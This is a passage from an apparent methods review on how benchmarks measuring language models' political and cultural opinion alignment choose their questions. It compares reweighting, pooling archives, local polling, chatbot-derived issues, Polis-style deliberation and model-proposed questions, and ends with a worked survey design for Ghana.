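| Study | What stays the same | Why it is not the direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Wightman and colleagues | Models and respondents | Both sets of questions come from one survey |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Models and countries | The main results combine the two archives |
| *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* | Models | Each archive surveyed different populations |
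| Khan and colleagues | Models and countries | All the questions come from Hofstede's questionnaire |

The last row refers to a separate experiment, in which Khan and colleagues tested whether a few of Hofstede's six dimensions were enough to group models and 65 countries by culture. With only some of the dimensions, the groupings were close to random and depended strongly on which dimensions the researchers included. This is a warning about narrow question sets, but it does not show the direction in which an archive's choice of questions biases a result.

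A partial test would take little effort. The World Values Survey interviewed 2,596 Americans in its seventh wave and asked where they stood between left and right. A researcher could measure how closely a current model's answers match those of left- and right-leaning Americans, first on that survey's questions and then on OpinionQA's. If the model matched the left more closely on only one set, that would be good evidence that the finding of a liberal lean depends on the questions. The researcher would have to define left and right similarly for both groups of respondents, and many issues would still be missing from both sets of questions.

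The test also needs enough questions to detect a change. Suppose the liberal lead is 0.038 on the archive and 0.010 on the new set, and each has a standard error of 0.012. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the leads is 0.028, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.012^2 + 0.012^2} = 0.017$$

The 95 percent interval for the change in the lead runs from −0.005 to 0.061. Because this includes zero, the lead may not have changed, even though it looks almost four times as large on the archive. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with several prompts, using each one on both sets.

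For issues that nobody has polled, the test would also need a new survey.

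## Widening the set of questions

A benchmark builder who wants a more representative set of questions has several options. They differ in whether they add missing issues and whether they come with human answers to compare a model with:

| Method | Adds missing issues? | Comes with human answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight existing questions | No | Yes |
| Pool regional and national archives | Only issues somebody has polled | Yes |
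| Write local questions and poll them | Yes | Yes, after a new survey |
| Take issues from what users ask models | Yes | Seldom |
| Let participants write statements for others to vote on | Yes | Yes, but each person votes on only some of them |
| Have a language model propose questions | Possibly | No |

Each method also brings a new selection, because something still determines which issues get in.

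### Reweighting and pooling existing questions

Reweighting is the cheapest option because it takes coders' time but no interviews. The builder gives each issue on an outside list a weight, matches the benchmark's questions to the issues, and recalculates the average. In the closest existing example, Santurkar and colleagues weighted OpinionQA's 23 broad topics equally to measure how consistently models align with the same groups. However, their topics came from the benchmark's own questions, so the weighting did not correct the benchmark to match an outside list.

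An issue with no questions cannot receive any weight. If the list gives tribal land 5 percent, the builder has to leave that part of the score blank or spread it over other topics, which hides the gap. Topics with few questions cause a milder problem. Suppose the list gives abortion 5 percent of the weight. Each of OpinionQA's four abortion questions would then determine 1.25 percent of the score, about 19 times its present share, and one of the four may be the forecast of whether abortion will be legal in 2050. The result also becomes less precise. If $w_q$ is the weight of question $q$, the effective number of questions is

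$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_q w_q^2}$$

This comes to about 814 instead of 1,498, assuming the questions are otherwise alike and independent. The new selection reflects the choices of whoever wrote the list.

Pooling archives can add issues that a benchmark's original sources left out. The builder collects the individual responses from several surveys, converts them to one format, and records who was asked each question. This also needs no interviews, but someone has to check translations, licences and sampling weights for every survey. *SimBench* includes Afrobarometer's questions in such a collection. All the models it evaluated simulated specific demographic groups less well than general populations, with average drops from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For this test, however, its builders narrowed the pooled questions to those on which groups differed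 most, so they consider the drops a likely upper bound.

The main drawback of adding local questions is that a smaller share of the questions is common to different countries. As that share falls, more of the difference between two countries' scores can come from the questions alone, as in GlobalOpinionQA, so the benchmark builder should report scores on shared and local questions separately. The pooled set also reflects the priorities of regional pollsters and their funders.

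### Writing local questions and polling them

A benchmark builder can pay for a survey on an issue that no archive covers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this for South Korea in *KorNAT*. They collected 1,644 keywords, 125 mainly from monthly reports on social conflicts and 1,519 from lists of frequent words in the news between August 2022 and July 2023. They found an average of eight news articles for each keyword and had GPT-3.5-Turbo draft questions from the keyword and one article at a time. Thirty-four people edited the drafts, and seven of them checked the questions again.

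The result was about 4,000 questions on social values, each with five options from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The researchers polled 6,174 Koreans and got an average of 219 answers per question. They excluded people who failed attention or consistency checks, and weighted the rest by age, sex, education, region and income. People aged 60 and over were about 11 percent of respondents but 20 percent of the population.

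Each model's score was the average share of Koreans who had chosen the same option as the model. Koreans disagreed so much that the best possible score was 0.450, and always answering "Neutral" scored 0.190. PaLM-2 scored highest of the seven models, at 0.331. HyperCLOVA X, which its developer had trained extensively on Korean text, scored only 0.253, but it led on a version of the score that treats "Neutral" as the right answer when neither side has a majority.

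The 219 answers for each of 4,000 questions add up to about 876,000. If each answer took ten seconds, respondents spent about 2,400 hours. Lee and colleagues give their minimum pay as 10,000 won an hour, at which rate those hours would cost 24 million won (under $20,000). Editing, platform fees and discarded answers would add to the cost. Spreading people over so many questions left only about 22 answers per question from each combination of age group and sex. With so few, a figure of 50 percent for one group could be off by about 21 points either way.

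News coverage is the new source of selection. More than nine in ten keywords came from the news lists, so a long-running dispute that produced few articles that year had little chance of being included. The drafts also went through a selection, since one question per article would have made about 13,000 drafts, three times the size of the final set. A benchmark built this way goes out of date quickly, and its builders recommend regular updates.

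### Taking issues from what people ask models

Records of chatbot conversations show what users bring up, unlike news lists, which show what journalists write about. To build *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of conversations. They kept English prompts, removed clearly irrelevant ones, and used GPT-4 to find 32,100 related to political issues. A clustering program grouped about 61 percent of these into 396 clusters of at least 15 prompts each. After removing spam, very toxic prompts and other unsuitable clusters, they took one issue from each of the remaining 212.

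IssueBench combines each of 212 political issues with neutral, positive and negative framings and with 3,916 templates drawn from real requests for help writing texts such as essays or raps. The resulting 2.49 million prompts were used to test eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, and another language model classified the stance of each text they wrote. When the framing was neutral, most of the texts each model wrote about an issue took the same stance, for at least 70 percent of issues.

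To compare the models with people, Röttger and colleagues had to use votes from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions, and could match only 20 of the 212 issues. For both voters and model texts, they subtracted the share against each issue from the share in favour. On 17 of the 20 issues, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, out of a possible 2.

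These results support the finding of a liberal lean, using questions from outside Pew and essays instead of multiple-choice answers. The support is limited because volunteers on a political website may not represent either party and the 20 issues may not represent American politics. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models clearly opposed it (about −0.5). A model can therefore be closer to Democrats than to Republicans without reflecting the division among Democrats.

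The issues follow the interests of people who used chatbots early. More than half of the 1.77 million prompts came from one collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 of its conversations and found that 76.3 percent were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Keeping only English prompts narrowed the set further, and the minimum cluster size excluded disputes that few users mentioned. A builder could reweight another benchmark by cluster size, but the largest cluster, with 540 prompts, would count 36 times as much as the smallest. Some popular issues, such as domestic violence, are hardly disputed, and 15 of the 212 issues concern historical events.

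For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In some conversations, participants had to raise a controversial subject or one "where people would disagree in your community, culture or country". The researchers paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £15,750 in total.

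As intended, the instruction led to more conversations about abortion, gender and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, while people with no guidance asked more about recipes and travel. Americans raised abortion more often than participants from any other region. The subject also affected how people ranked the models. Zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations on controversial subjects but low in unguided ones, and the reverse was true of Claude 2.

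PRISM does not provide opinion distributions, because participants rated the models' replies instead of answering a common set of questions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) notes that PRISM lacks the natural overlap in opening prompts found in the Community Alignment Dataset. There are small exceptions, such as 14 people who all asked whether God exists, half of them religious. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who were disproportionately White, Western and educated. A benchmark builder could still give the same instruction to a representative sample, then poll people on the disputes that participants name.

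### Letting participants write the statements

Polis is an open-source consultation platform where participants vote on statements and can submit short ones of their own for others to vote on. An organiser writes a few opening statements. Participants choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and the software groups people who vote alike.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) used Polis to let 1,002 American adults propose principles for a chatbot. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and the researchers turned those with the broadest support into principles for training a model. That model showed less social bias than one trained on principles from the developer, Anthropic, and performed equally well on language and mathematics tests.

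A benchmark would need different statements from the same data. The researchers ranked each statement by multiplying the probabilities of agreement in the two groups that Polis had found:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

A statement with 90 percent agreement in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72 (0.90 × 0.80), just below Huang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.723. If the groups split 95 to 20, the statement scores only 0.19, although this is the kind of disagreement a benchmark is meant to capture. Benchmark builders should therefore start from the full voting record, which Huang and colleagues released. The median score was 0.70, or about 84 percent agreement in each group if both agreed equally, which means many of the statements were not very contested.

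The organiser has a lot of influence over which statements people vote on. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 opening statements because pilot participants were often confused without them. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Their moderators removed duplicates and nonsense, but also a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so, even though people could easily disagree about the proposal. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the moderation flag removed roughly half the statements in each of several Polis consultations, including off-topic statements and ones nobody had voted on.

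Participants in the chatbot study cast only about 38 votes each on average. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis consultations with at least 100 voters each and found that participants had access to less than half of the statements. The platform prioritises some statements over others, and statements submitted late have less time to collect votes. The votes on two statements may therefore come from quite different people. To use a statement as a survey question, a builder should put it to a new random sample.

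Some platforms predict the missing votes. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes Remesh, where participants answer a moderator's question in their own words and vote on some of one another's answers. A system based on a language model infers the other votes, with an accuracy of 75 to 80 percent according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). A benchmark that treats the inferred votes as human answers would partly compare one language model with another.

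Global Dialogues, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, uses Remesh to ask people around the world about AI. According to its *How the World Lives with AI*, the non-profit held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries and found, for example, that 37 percent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, describes using the answers to test how well models predict particular groups' responses.

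The organisers of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* choose the questions to which participants write answers. They repeat some questions in every round and invite research labs, AI companies, governments and civil society organisations to submit others. The questions are about AI, so they cannot fill gaps on family law or land. One round has about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, an average of 14 per country, which is far too few to estimate national opinion.

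### Having a language model propose questions

A model can produce hundreds of questions in minutes at almost no cost, and Lee and colleagues used one to write the first drafts of KorNAT's questions, partly to reduce human bias. But a model may leave out disputes that its training text seldom covers, or present one side as settled. In KorNAT, the keywords came from people and news lists, so the model had less influence over which issues were covered. It could still affect which disagreement in an article became a question.

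A more automated example is CultureSynth-7, a set of factual questions in seven languages that Branco and colleagues discuss in their review. Its builders used a list of 12 domains and 130 narrower topics, and had a system retrieve facts and write questions and answers. This method can write questions for a list of topics, but the list still limits what the questions cover, and answers to factual questions do not show what people disagree about.

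*DOCKET* (2026) gives some evidence of what models leave out when they raise points themselves. It draws on 42.3 million public comments on proposed United States regulations. *DOCKET* asked models how a rule should change and compared their answers with what commenters had said. The models mostly made claims that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely made those of unions, advocates or individuals. Telling the models to answer as particular kinds of people did not change this. If models propose survey questions in a similar way, they are likely to leave out disputes that matter to workers or small groups.

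Using a second model may not help much. Röttger and colleagues found that models took very similar stances on most issues, though Qwen, a Chinese model, differed most clearly from the others on Chinese politics. A better check is to compare the model's proposals with issues that people named independently. If the model proposes 70 percent of the issues that city residents named but only 30 percent of those that villagers named, the builder knows that the coverage of village issues needs more work. A safer use of a model is to help word the questions after people have nominated the issues.

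### An argument against using surveys

All these methods assume that survey answers, or something like them, are the right standard. Branco and colleagues (April 2026) reject this assumption for measuring cultural alignment. They argue that a culture is what its members recognise as their own, and that this usually has little to do with the class and education categories researchers use to group survey answers. Portuguese people of all educational levels enjoy fado, for example. Branco and colleagues also criticise question writers who apply the same outside categories to every country.

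Their alternative is a set of 327 questions about Portugal, written by nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 and checked by a separate team. Each question must be factual and have one answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. A 70-billion-parameter model tuned for Portuguese beat the general model it was built on by 14 percentage points on this set, but by less than 2 on a more conventional one. However, scores on the new set are low partly because the rules say that ideally ChatGPT and similar models should get a question wrong.

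The criticism of categories chosen by outsiders is fair, and a benchmark builder should let local people nominate issues. But the alternative measures cultural knowledge rather than opinion. Its rules exclude contested questions, giving as an example the question of who is right in the debate over legalising abortion. A model could know Portuguese dates and customs well and still give answers on abortion that few Portuguese people share.

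KorNAT, which has both factual and opinion questions, shows that a model can do well on one kind and poorly on the other. HyperCLOVA X scored highest on the factual questions, with 70.7 percent, but second to last on the main opinion score. Surveys can also estimate how many people hold each view, with a known margin of error, and identify which groups disagree, which nine students cannot do. A survey could even test the claim about fado by asking people with different levels of education whether they like it.

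### A design for one country

A builder could combine several of these methods for Ghana, using a common core of questions to compare it with other countries and a local module to compare groups within it. The numbers below are one reasonable set of choices.

**Nominating issues.** Interviewers ask a random sample of 600 adults, in their own languages, to name up to three things that people in their community or in Ghana disagree about. An issue that one person in 200 would name has a 95 percent chance of coming up at least once. Experience with Polis suggests that people need examples, so the interviewers give a few from another country to avoid suggesting Ghanaian issues. The builder adds issues from court cases, bills and local-language radio. Two coders then merge duplicates and write each entry as a disagreement.

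In a pilot, 200 people answer a draft question on each issue, with the questions divided among several samples to keep interviews short. The builder drops an issue if fewer than 10 percent of respondents take the smaller side. This threshold is looser than the 20 percent rule for the finished benchmark because a small pilot can't reveal disputes within minority groups.

Suppose 100 issues remain. The 20 nominated by the most people go into the local module, along with 20 drawn at random from the other 80. The random draw gives less prominent disputes a known chance of inclusion. Each issue gets two questions, so the module has 80 questions. One question about village land could ask whether the chief, the district assembly or the families farming it should decide who uses it. The other could ask whether a chief should be able to lease it to a company without the farmers' consent. The options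 in the first question have no natural order, so the Jensen-Shannon distance suits it better than OpinionQA's measure, which assumes ordered options.

The common core has 40 opinion questions, four on each of ten topics, that people in all the comparison countries answered in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. People in different countries may understand these questions differently, so the builder should ask a few dozen Ghanaians what each one means to them, and should compare answers question by question instead of combining them into a scale. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) raise the further question in *Large language model psychometrics* of whether a concept such as values means the same for models as for people.

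**Polling.** Interviewers put all 120 questions to 2,400 adults. At $83 per interview, the estimate for Pew's India study, this would cost about $200,000, plus the cost of the nomination survey and pilot. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample would have 240 people. For a question that splits the group evenly, the margin of error would be about 6 points, or somewhat larger if the interviews are clustered in villages. The comparison countries' answers would be several years older, so the builder should treat differences on fast-changing issues with caution.

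The main local score gives each of the 100 issues equal weight. Each of the top 20 counts for 1 percent, and each of the 20 drawn at random counts for 4 percent, because it also represents three issues that nobody polled. A second version weights each issue by the number of people who nominated it, again multiplying by four for those drawn at random. The builder publishes both sets of weights with a date before running any model on the questions, even as a trial. If the two versions put different groups closest to a model, the conclusion depends on the weights, and the builder should say so. The core has its own score, which gives each topic a tenth of the weight, and the builder never averages it with the local score.

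Questions that a model refuses to answer stay in the inventory. Lee and colleagues omitted refusals, and GPT-4 declined an average of 557 of KorNAT's roughly 4,000 opinion questions. The builder should report refusals by issue so that readers can see which disputes a model's score leaves out.

The documentation should disclose:

- the exact conclusion the benchmark is meant to support, and the population and period it covers
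- every nominated issue, where it came from, and why it was kept or dropped
- the number of nominators by region, language, religion, age and sex, and the examples they were given
- who paid for the survey, who wrote the questions, and whether any funder proposed or removed an issue
- any language model used to find issues or draft questions, with its prompts and the drafts that people rejected
- the full questionnaire in every language, the interview dates, and the response and refusal rates
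- both sets of weights, the date of publication, and any later change
- the model's prompts, its refusals by issue, and its scores with and without each topic
- known disputes that the benchmark does not cover, including those that the pilot or the random draw excluded
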